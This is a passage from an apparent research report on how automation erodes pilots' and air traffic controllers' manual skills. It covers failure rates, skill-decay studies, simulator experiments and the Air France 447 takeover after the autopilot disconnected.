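4. Skills fade when people do not use them.
5. Failures are too rare to serve as practice.
6. Somebody therefore has to arrange practice.

An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that years of monitoring can make an experienced operator perform like an inexperienced one. When he takes over, he may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy control. Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Something has usually gone wrong when a person takes over, so the job then needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge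 concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

The third step applies only to work an assistant has taken over. Controllers who use current conflict-detection tools still find the solutions themselves, so they practise that skill every day. Conflict-resolution software would end much of that practice.

### How often one controller meets a failure

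For example, if a tool fails once in every 10,000 working hours and a controller works 1,500 hours a year, the controller would encounter a failure about once every seven years. If failures occur at random, about 22% of controllers would encounter none in ten years.

An organisation with 1,000 controllers, each using a separate copy of the tool, has 150 failures a year, or one every two or three days. Its managers could easily conclude that staff are used to handling failures, although most have not handled one for years.

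A tool that fails once in seven years gives its users too little practice at doing the task manually, unless the skill hardly fades. Weekly failures would keep them in practice, as Bainbridge noted of plants with frequent alarms, but nobody would want to buy a tool that unreliable.

### Backups that fail together

A second tool could make complete failure too rare to justify regular practice for that event alone, if the two tools fail independently. If each tool fails in one hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, and the 1,000 controllers would together see this about once in 67 years.

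But if just 1% of failures affect both tools, a double failure happens once in a million hours, and the same workforce sees three every two years. The case for relying on backups therefore depends almost entirely on the tools failing independently, which is difficult to verify.

The FAA's communications networks have repeatedly lacked a working backup. In September 2025, two cut cables disabled both the primary and secondary data paths serving Dallas, and a contractor had failed to make sure that the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. A year later, a construction crew in New Jersey cut a fibre line that was already serving as a backup. The FAA's contractor had switched to it after error messages appeared on the main circuit, according to *US flight shutdown exposes deepening air traffic network crisis* (2026).

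These telecommunications networks are ageing, and a modern design might do much better. But duplication protects mainly against equipment that stops working, and if a conflict detector misses a slow-climbing aircraft, an identical copy will miss it too.

### Stopping or thinning the traffic

A plant operator can often shut the process down, but Bainbridge recognised that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised. When a network failure led the FAA to stop departures across the United States on 13 November 2026, nearly 3,500 aircraft were already airborne, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

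Reducing traffic makes the controller's work easier. Cutting the traffic in a sector from 20 aircraft to 10 reduces the number of pairs she has to compare from 190 to 45. But the reduction takes time, and until it helps, she has to separate the aircraft already in the sector. She therefore still needs her full skill at the start, though for a shorter period.

The objection is much stronger for planning tools. If software that recommends routes to traffic managers breaks down, they can hold flights on the ground while they work out a plan, although this causes delays. It makes sense to spend less on preserving manual skill in this work than in jobs where people must make the next decision within a minute.

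### When software takes over from the pilot

The second step of the argument, that a person has to take over, is not always true. Bainbridge herself thought that failures that unfold within seconds required a reliable automatic response. Two systems now in service take control when a pilot does not act.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft compares the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that before the system existed, the US Air Force had 34 F-16 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

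The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. That is strong evidence for the conditions tested. The count of saves is less informative, because it omits any crashes the system failed to prevent, and people disagree about what counts as a save. For the F-22, which uses a simpler version, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Even so, software is clearly the better fallback when the pilot is unconscious and cannot pull up.

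In small aircraft and business jets, a passenger can start Garmin's Autoland with a button, or it starts by itself when the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, and lands. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but it had only one recorded use in a real emergency, according to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*.

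That emergency occurred on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure, which automatically activated Autoland. The system landed the aircraft safely near Denver. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that both pilots were conscious and chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it because conditions were complex. They were ready to resume manual control if it malfunctioned, according to the operator's statement quoted in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*. The event is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but not that it makes capable people unnecessary. One success is also very little evidence about its failure rate, so confidence in it has to rest mainly on the testing behind its certification.

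Autoland, an automatic fallback for the pilot, also depends on urgent work by air traffic controllers. After its first distress call, it pauses for 25 seconds so that they can move conflicting traffic, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.

Software's great advantage as a fallback is that it does not lose skill through disuse. Autoland can go unused for years and still fly the approach as it did in testing, if its equipment and data are in order. But Autoland and Auto GCAS take over from a person who has stopped coping, whereas Bainbridge was concerned with people taking over from failed machines. Both systems also need working sensors and a correct position, which a failure may have taken away.

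Both also have a narrow task. Pulling up is nearly always the right response to approaching ground, while a controller who loses an assistant may have to manage 20 aircraft for hours. An automatic fallback would have to do most of her job using separate data. Neither Hawk nor Falcon passed even the trainees' exam, so for now the fallback in a control room is still a person.

### How better tools can weaken the reserve

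Few people dispute that unused skills fade, though some fade faster than others. The experiments on pilots and controllers need separate treatment. Evidence that relying on machine learning erodes skills comes mainly from medicine and is disputed. In one study, after hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas (a type of growth) in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and other measures did not fall significantly.

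Even if everyone foresees the decay, an organisation may have good reasons to allow it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The staff's skill in each period is whatever survives from the period before, plus whatever recent practice and training have added. The organisation chooses how much practice to pay for, knowing that skill fades and bearing the full cost of missed errors. The simulation gave these detection rates:

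| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the checker finds nearly every error, extra human skill catches few more, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice. Its staff are then poorly prepared when the checker fails. They recover because the organisation starts retraining them at once, but in air traffic control the first conflict between aircraft may come long before the training takes effect.

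The model also provides the best argument against arranging practice. Averaged over working and failed periods, the organisation with the most informative checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative. If only the average matters, letting skills fade can be the right decision. But an air traffic service also has to keep aircraft apart while the checker is down, so it needs a minimum standard for that period. In the simulation, guaranteeing that at least 50% of errors are detected whenever the checker fails raises the total cost by about 15% for the organisation with the most informative checker.

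A plan to retrain people after a failure does not meet such a standard. Suppose that staff lose 10% of their skill each period and that new training takes four periods to help. To stay above the minimum until then, they must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum. These figures are invented for a general checking task, and nobody has fitted the model to controllers or pilots. Still, the model shows that skill can decline without carelessness and that a better assistant can make the decline worse.

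### The cost and risk of practice

Practice takes time from normal work and can itself be dangerous. Suppose the controller who meets a failure once in seven years practises without the tool for one hour a month. That takes less than 1% of her working time, but adds up to about 80 hours of practice for each failure.

If she practises on live traffic, the practice carries some risk. Suppose it lowers her chance of a serious error during a failure by ten percentage points. It then improves safety overall only if it causes fewer than one serious error per 800 hours of practice. Practising when traffic is light would help keep the risk down but prepare her less well for a failure at a busy time.

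Fighter training shows how dangerous practice can be. One of the pilots Auto GCAS saved was a student who lost consciousness during a training mission. In 2021, according to Popular Science, an F-22 pilot practising combat manoeuvres lost sight of the other aircraft and dived towards the Pacific before the software intervened. Airline and control-room practice is far gentler, but it also exposes real aircraft to mistakes by people who are out of practice.

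Simulators avoid that risk, but realistic ones are expensive. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended using simulators to teach general strategies, with unusual events known to the trainer but not the trainee.

### Skills lost and skills never learned

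The operators Bainbridge described had once run their plants by hand. She reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. A pilot who has lost a skill may recover it with a refresher course, but someone who trained with an assistant from the first day may have to learn it for the first time.

A workforce can lose its manual skills too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose controllers work for 30 years and retire at a steady rate. Ten years after a conflict-resolution tool is introduced, only a third of them have never worked without it. The tool may have failed several times by then without serious consequences because controllers who had worked without it knew what to do. A good record in those years would be weak evidence of how well the workforce will handle failures once those controllers have retired.

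Researchers in medicine call the failure to develop a skill in the first place "never-skilling". *AI as Teammate* (2026) notes that there is still no direct evidence of it in clinical trainees. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), on cancer diagnosis, raises the possibility that people also learn from the AI predictions they use. That seems most likely when learners attempt the case before they see the AI's answer.

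*AI as Teammate* also suggests that never-skilling is harder to detect than skill loss, because assessments that look for a decline from earlier competence will not find one. If a new controller is first tested without the assistant after two years of working with it, a poor result becomes the baseline, and the same result a year later looks stable. To detect this, the training college would have to compare new entrants with people who learned the work without the assistant, or with a fixed standard set before it arrived.

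## Which skills fade without practice

Bainbridge's argument rests on the claim that people lose skills they do not use. How serious this is for pilots and controllers depends on which skills they lose and how soon. A pilot who has hardly flown by hand for a year may still hold a steady course but forget to start the next descent.

### How fast skills fade in general

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical experiment, people learned a task, took a test, went without practice for a while and took the test again. To put different tests on one scale, Arthur and colleagues divided the change in the average score by the spread of individual scores:

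***d* = (average at the later test − average just after training) / standard deviation.**

If trainees average 80 points right after training, with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 points six months later, *d* is −1. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee after six months does worse than about 84% of the group did right after training.

People lost almost nothing when the second test came within a day, and more than one standard deviation after a year or more. The paper's summary gives the loss after a year as 1.4 standard deviations, while its detailed results give 1.27, from only three data points. A loss of 1.4 means that the average person scores lower than about 92% of people did just after training, but Arthur and colleagues misread it as leaving people at less than 92% of their earlier performance.

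Half of the results came from gaps of one to seven days, where the average loss was 1.01. The average loss was smaller, at 0.65, for gaps of one to three months. People are unlikely to regain a skill by waiting longer, so the experiments with longer gaps probably used different tasks.

The comparisons between types of task are more useful:

| Comparison | Smaller average loss | Larger average loss |
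|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Physical: 0.75 | Cognitive: 1.15 |
| What the test scored | Speed: 0.32 | Accuracy: 1.00 |
| Origin of the task | Real life: 0.93 | Laboratory: 0.98 |
| Conditions at the later test | Similar to training: 0.94 | Different: 2.07 |

The gap between physical and cognitive tasks partly reflects how researchers scored them. They measured speed in 19 of the 69 results on physical tasks, but in only 14 of the 109 on cognitive tasks. Even if the kind of score were all that mattered, this imbalance would produce a gap of about 0.1, a quarter of the one observed. The figure for conditions that differ from training would be very relevant to automation failures, which seldom resemble a training exercise, but it comes from only four data points.

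Pilots and controllers also depend on fixed procedures, such as preflight checks. Earlier research had found that these fade faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but most of their results on continuous tasks came from cognitive tasks, which fade faster anyway. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, again linked greater skill loss to fixed procedures, as well as to longer gaps without practice and heavier cognitive demands.

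The largest analysis so far, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. Losses grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month on tests of accuracy, and by 0.06 on tests of speed or a mix of the two. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 11 months for mixed scores and 13 months for speed.

Those rates apply only to skills with a physical component. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the analysis, excludes tasks whose only output is speech, such as reciting the steps of a recipe. The rates may therefore be of some use for estimating how fast people lose the ability to fly an approach by hand, but of little use for the ability to work out mentally whether two aircraft will meet.

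They also describe people who learned a skill and then seldom or never used it. Airline pilots, however, have practised for thousands of hours, which should slow the loss of skill, and they still do some flying despite automation. So researchers have to test pilots to find out what they lose.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from an experiment published in 1971 by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether automation causes a similar loss in pilots who keep flying.

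Seven captains and nine first officers from US airlines volunteered. They averaged 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the past year. They flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. A copilot working for the researchers carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

To test scanning and control, the researchers varied the automation but kept the planned route in the flight management system. With full automation, the autopilot flew and the autothrottle set the engine power. In another condition, pilots flew by hand but kept the autothrottle and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the last, they flew by hand without the flight director and set the power themselves. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised flying by hand with the flight director on, but only two said they sometimes practised without it.

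The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. They did not test full automation on the approach or on the missed approach, the climb away after abandoning a landing:

| Errors | Full automation | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
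|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: alignment with runway | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: descent path | – | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | – | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | – | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
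| Missed approach: speed | – | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The differences during arrival and approach could be due to chance. The difference in speed errors on the missed approach was probably not due to chance, but the paper gives two versions of it. The 12 errors are listed under flying without the flight director in its table, but under flying with it in its text. A summary by the Flight Safety Foundation (2015) repeats both versions. The table's version is more plausible, because pilots without the flight director also had to control the power.

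In the navigation test, the pilots had to fly without the flight management system and navigate by radio beacons on the ground. All 16 had learned to do this in early training, but none still practised it.

| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
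| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

The pilots could still operate the equipment, but they had trouble consulting the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next. Fifteen of the 16 made at least one navigation error. Four read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Four, possibly including some of the same pilots, did not set the printed approach course and passed at least two nautical miles to the side of the missed approach point.

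Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were largely intact, while their navigation had suffered. Error rates differed modestly. Pilots made 34 errors in 336 opportunities (10%) when flying by hand without the flight director, and 27 in 160 (17%) when navigating by beacon. The errors differed far more in size. Pilots who missed an altitude were off by an average of about 730 feet during the hand-flown arrival and 4,686 feet when navigating. The few who strayed from the approach path when flying by hand also noticed quickly and climbed away.

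The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would normally announce them:

| Pilots who... | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was off | All airspeed readings were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |
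| diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many did not follow it up. All five who failed to check another altimeter left their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had one that read correctly. During the airspeed fault, no instrument showed the true speed, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen responded by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots resolved the problem within two stall warnings, while the others had four to 13.

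Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better with any of the faults, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar examples. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, but this correlation does not show that daydreaming had eroded their skills.

The experiment could not measure how much skill these pilots had lost, because they had not taken the same tests before moving to automated aircraft. Some may never have been good at diagnosing a false airspeed reading. The pilots had also practiced the two sets of skills unequally, since most still did some hand flying but none navigated by beacon. Navigation may have suffered more because it is cognitive, because the pilots had stopped doing it, or for both reasons.

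### Recent flying and career experience

Ebbatson found in 2009 that pilots who had flown more by hand in the weeks before a test did better than those who had flown less, according to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. This recent practice mattered more than the hours a pilot had accumulated over a career. Casner and colleagues interpret a 2010 paper by Ebbatson and others as evidence of "rustiness", with few errors that would matter in operation.

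Ebbatson expected a stronger effect in long-haul pilots, who make few landings. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested such pilots in *Flying the Needles* (2016). A European airline randomly selected 126 of its pilots, from short-haul crews on the Airbus A320 and long-haul crews on the larger A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the groups' averages:

| Group | Pilots | Age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
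|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24 | 3.5 |

If pilots fly the last three minutes of each landing by hand, a long-haul first officer gets about seven minutes of practice a month and a short-haul colleague gets 48.

In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich. The pilots had to follow the landing system's signals by hand in gusty wind and could not see the runway until they were 270 feet above the ground. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and this distinction predicted accuracy better than any other factor. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total flying hours or time since flight school.

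Including both ranks helps separate the effects of practice from those of age. The short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school earlier, but they landed about seven times as often. But the design cannot separate the effects of practice from those of the aircraft, because every long-haul pilot flew an A340 simulator and every short-haul pilot an A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the A340 weighs more than four times as much. Researchers could separate these effects by testing the same pilots in the same simulator before and after they changed fleets.

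Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared the two extremes in 2014, with 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers from what may be the same airline. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded the deviation that a licence test allows. With so few pilots, that difference could be due to chance. But the captains' typical deviation was also more than twice that of the first officers, a difference far too consistent to be due to chance. The captains were 20 years older on average, so this comparison is weaker evidence about practice than the one with four groups.

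Some of the deviation may come from how pilots choose to fly. *Stirring the Pot* distinguishes pilots who keep correcting towards the ideal path from those who accept a small, steady offset. On the descent path, 78% of short-haul pilots and 57% of long-haul pilots mostly kept correcting. A long-haul pilot who accepts an offset may have lost the fine control needed to keep correcting, or may be saving effort. The pilots were told to fly as accurately as possible, which makes a loss of fine control more likely but does not prove it.

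### Why the pilot studies seem to disagree

Casner and colleagues describe hand flying as largely intact, while *Flying the Needles* concludes that it erodes. Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) is more pessimistic than either. In that study, thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the pilots had also rated their own skills higher than their results justified.

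Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured errors. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, usually two dots from the centre. The Munich researchers used the licensing limit of one dot and also recorded much smaller deviations. If a pilot's largest deviation grew from 0.4 to 0.9 dots after a year of little practice, it would have more than doubled, but the pilot would still pass the licence test, and Casner and colleagues would count no error.

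A precise record of the flight path can still miss a decline in skill if the pilot compensates by working harder. *Stirring the Pot* cites experiments by Ebbatson and colleagues in which pilots flew approaches with even or uneven engine thrust. Their paths were about equally accurate in both cases, but they moved the controls differently. A pilot whose skill has faded may likewise stay on the path but have less attention to spare for the radio or a second fault.

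The samples differed too. Casner's pilots were volunteers, and Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues warn that volunteers for such tests tend to be more skilled. Casner and colleagues found no effect of recent practice, but only two of their 16 pilots practised without the flight director, so they had little chance of finding one.

These results are reasonably consistent. Pilots who once thoroughly learned to fly by hand seem to become less precise without practice, though most stay within safe limits in a single test. The Munich figures are a reason not to be complacent about those who don't. For cognitive skills, the evidence points to larger and more dangerous errors, but it depends heavily on one experiment with 16 people. No study here tested both kinds of skill in pilots with known and equal amounts of recent practice.

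Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of about two dozen airlines surveyed admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' proficiency in manual flying. At one airline outside Europe, flight data showed that 25–30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This is poor technique, but without figures from earlier years it doesn't show that the pilots' skills have declined. All of these studies concern conventional automation.

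### The skills controllers need without their tools

Almost everything air traffic controllers do without assistance is cognitive. If cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones in this work, as they do in the laboratory, controllers' skills should be among the quicker to fade.

One of these skills is projecting where aircraft will be. Suppose two flights are at the same height, on paths that cross at a right angle. Flight A is 40 miles from the crossing point and covers 8 miles a minute. Flight B is 49 miles from it and covers 7 miles a minute. A will get there in five minutes and B in seven, and they will pass about 10 miles apart. If B starts 7 miles closer to the crossing point, they will pass just over 5 miles apart, barely more than the minimum separation for en-route traffic in the UK. A controller has to see that difference quickly, often while one aircraft is also climbing, and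 do the same for many other pairs.

A controller also has to keep a mental picture of the traffic, including which aircraft are climbing, what each pilot has agreed to do and which problems can wait. Sequencing is the skill of merging arrivals from several directions into one line, with only as much space between them as necessary. Speeding up one aircraft affects every aircraft behind it. If the radar fails, the controller has to work from pilots' reports of their position, height and expected times, and keep aircraft much further apart.

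Controllers still resolve conflicts themselves, so they use some of these skills daily. In a busy radar sector, they get almost no practice at controlling without radar, much as the 747 pilots got little practice at beacon navigation. Software that resolves conflicts could also reduce their practice at projection and sequencing.

*ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a paper from the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, lists other abilities that controllers rely on, including memory, setting priorities and making quick decisions under pressure. It also cites ICAO's competencies for controllers, which include noticing that equipment has degraded, judging the effect and devising a solution when no procedure exists. Few controllers can practise devising such solutions on an ordinary shift.

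IFATCA accepts that some skills may become unimportant, as happened when radar arrived in the 1950s, but says it is very hard to identify which. If an employer lets controllers' skills decline, IFATCA wants it to reduce the volume and complexity of traffic to match their new skill level when a system fails. This is sensible, but someone would first have to measure that level. A manager who believes a controller can handle 15 aircraft unaided, when she can now handle only 10, will cut traffic too little.

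### What the 14-hour rule covers

Procter and Rouncefield report that UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their validation, the approval to work a particular sector. A controller who works 1,500 hours a year does nearly nine times the annual minimum of 168 hours, so the requirement mainly affects people who spend most of their time on other duties.

The number of hours a controller works is a poor measure of which skills she has used. If every tool was working for all 14 hours, she has practised using the tools and doing the work they don't do. She may not have judged any crossings without help or worked without radar.

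The rule on minimum hours would become more important if an AI agent controlled the sector and the controller only supervised it, an arrangement that Procter and Rouncefield consider possible. They cite several warnings that controllers could lose skills this way. If the agent did 90% of the controlling, a controller on duty for 125 hours a month would control traffic for only 12.5 hours, which is below the minimum. Regulators would have to decide whether supervising hours also count. If those hours counted, a controller could stay qualified for years with very little practice.

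### Measuring the loss in controllers

Neither IFATCA nor Procter and Rouncefield report measurements of how much controllers' skills have declined. Their concern is reasonable given the results from pilots and laboratories, but an air traffic service cannot use those results to determine how often its controllers need to practise or which skill will fail first.

The best-known measurement of professionals before and after the arrival of an AI assistant is the 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell after AI arrived. The patients before and after were not fully comparable, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the study also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, the stage at which they examine the bowel. An earlier randomised trial found that the same type of AI assistance did not improve detection, which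 makes it harder to argue that doctors had come to depend on it. The study is a reason to look for skill loss in other professions, but it does not show how large the loss would be in controllers.

A study of air traffic controllers could use simulated traffic of fixed difficulty, which would avoid the problem that medical studies face when their patients change. Researchers would test how controllers perform without the new AI tool, once before it is introduced and again 6, 12 and 24 months afterwards. A comparison group would continue to work without the tool. The study should also include some new controllers, who may never learn the skills that their older colleagues are losing.

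Each exercise should begin with a normal handover, so that the controller knows the traffic before the tool is switched off. Otherwise, a poor result could reflect unfamiliarity with the traffic as well as lost skill. The researchers could then measure each skill separately. They could test projection by pausing the traffic and asking how far apart two aircraft will pass, and the traffic picture by hiding the screen and asking which aircraft are climbing. They could test sequencing by comparing the gaps between arrivals with the gaps required. A separate exercise would cover control without radar.

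*Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that people may trade speed for accuracy and relearn a skill while taking the test, so the scores would need careful interpretation. A controller who has become less sure of her projections might keep aircraft just as safe by leaving 12 miles between them instead of seven, so the researchers would have to record delays and spacing as well as conflicts. The first few minutes would be the most informative, because she may recover much of her lost skill within an hour, and she would not have that hour in a real failure.

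The study would also have to be larger than most experiments with controllers. Researchers would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of half a standard deviation, if they tested everyone only once. Testing the same people before and after would reduce the number to about 38 per group, if the two scores correlated at 0.7. MAHALO, one of the larger experiments on AI advice, had 34 controllers in total. An air traffic service could test enough controllers by building the tests into its regular competence checks, as long as it started before the new tool went into service.

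## Taking over when cockpit systems fail or mislead

The first few minutes after a failure are critical in a cockpit too. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilots have to fly the aircraft while they find out what went wrong. Investigators have used flight recorders to reconstruct several of these takeovers almost second by second. None of the systems involved used machine learning.

### The steps of a takeover

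A successful takeover has five steps:

1. Notice that something has changed.
2. Identify which information is still reliable.
3. Stabilise the aircraft.
4. Diagnose the fault.
5. Decide what to switch off.

Pilots may have to change the order of the steps or repeat one. They often have to stabilise the aircraft before they have time to diagnose the fault, and sometimes they don't need a diagnosis to do it. If the airspeed readings are false, for example, pilots can hold a nose angle and an engine setting that they know will keep the aircraft flying safely, and work out the cause later.

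Only the third step depends mainly on handling skill, while the others depend on knowledge, attention and what the cockpit displays. The second step is particularly hard when two normally trustworthy sources disagree, as when a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions before the Überlingen collision of 2002. A pilot who trusts the wrong source may fly towards danger despite handling the aircraft well.

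The first step is easy when an alert announces the loss of a system. Misleading automation can make every step harder, and the last step becomes urgent if the faulty system keeps moving the controls.

### Air France 447: an announced loss

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that the aircraft uses to measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected.

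The flight control computers also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The timeline below comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents.

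| Time since autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the flying pilot applies full power and pulls the nose up |
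| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots, and the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2 min 10 s | The flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4 min 12 s | The ground proximity warning sounds |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

All 228 people on board died. The speed readings were initially wrong for only 29 seconds on the left and at most 61 seconds on the right. By the time they recovered, the aircraft was in or close to a stall, and the stall soon made the readings invalid again.

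The flying pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds and moved the stick almost fully from side to side. Even in backup mode, the controls would have held the aircraft nearly level with hardly any help, so he needed only small corrections, mainly to keep the wings level. Instead, the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which it could do only by losing speed. As a rough example, an aircraft moving through the air at 470 knots that gains 3,000 feet purely by trading speed for height slows to about 390 knots.

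BEA attributed the flying pilot's abrupt first movements to the shock of the disconnection, a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and the unfamiliar response of the controls. It could not establish why he kept pulling up. It considered, among other possible reasons, that he was concentrating on keeping the wings level and that, before the failure, he had wanted to climb out of the cloud. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and repeatedly told him to descend, but the flying pilot did not lower the nose far enough.

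The crew quickly recognised the loss of speed information, but neither copilot called for the procedure for it. Both had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, at low altitude and without the stream of failure messages that appeared on the real flight. Neither mentioned the stall warning. In training, the flying pilot had met that warning only at low altitude and when he was expecting it. BEA thought he might have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He later said he had the impression of speed, and he cut the engines to idle.

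The captain had not seen the climb, and when he came back, the displays showed an altitude close to the one when he left. His colleagues told him they had lost control and tried everything, but they could not tell him what had happened.

The computers detected that the speed readings disagreed but displayed no message saying so. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One message gave a maximum speed, but none gave a minimum. The flight director's steering guidance disappeared and came back several times, and just before the continuous stall warning it was indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before that warning.

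The design of the stall warning made recovery harder still. The computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, only to stop when he raised the nose again. A pilot relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

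The crew also left the flight director on, although the procedure for unreliable airspeed is to disconnect it. The monitoring pilot switched the flying pilot's display to another source of speed data just before the original source recovered, which prolonged the false reading.

In the earlier cases of lost airspeed readings that BEA studied, crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Airlines and regulators had considered the risk under control because those aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths. This suggests that a crew could survive the fault without diagnosing it, as long as nobody made large control movements in the meantime.

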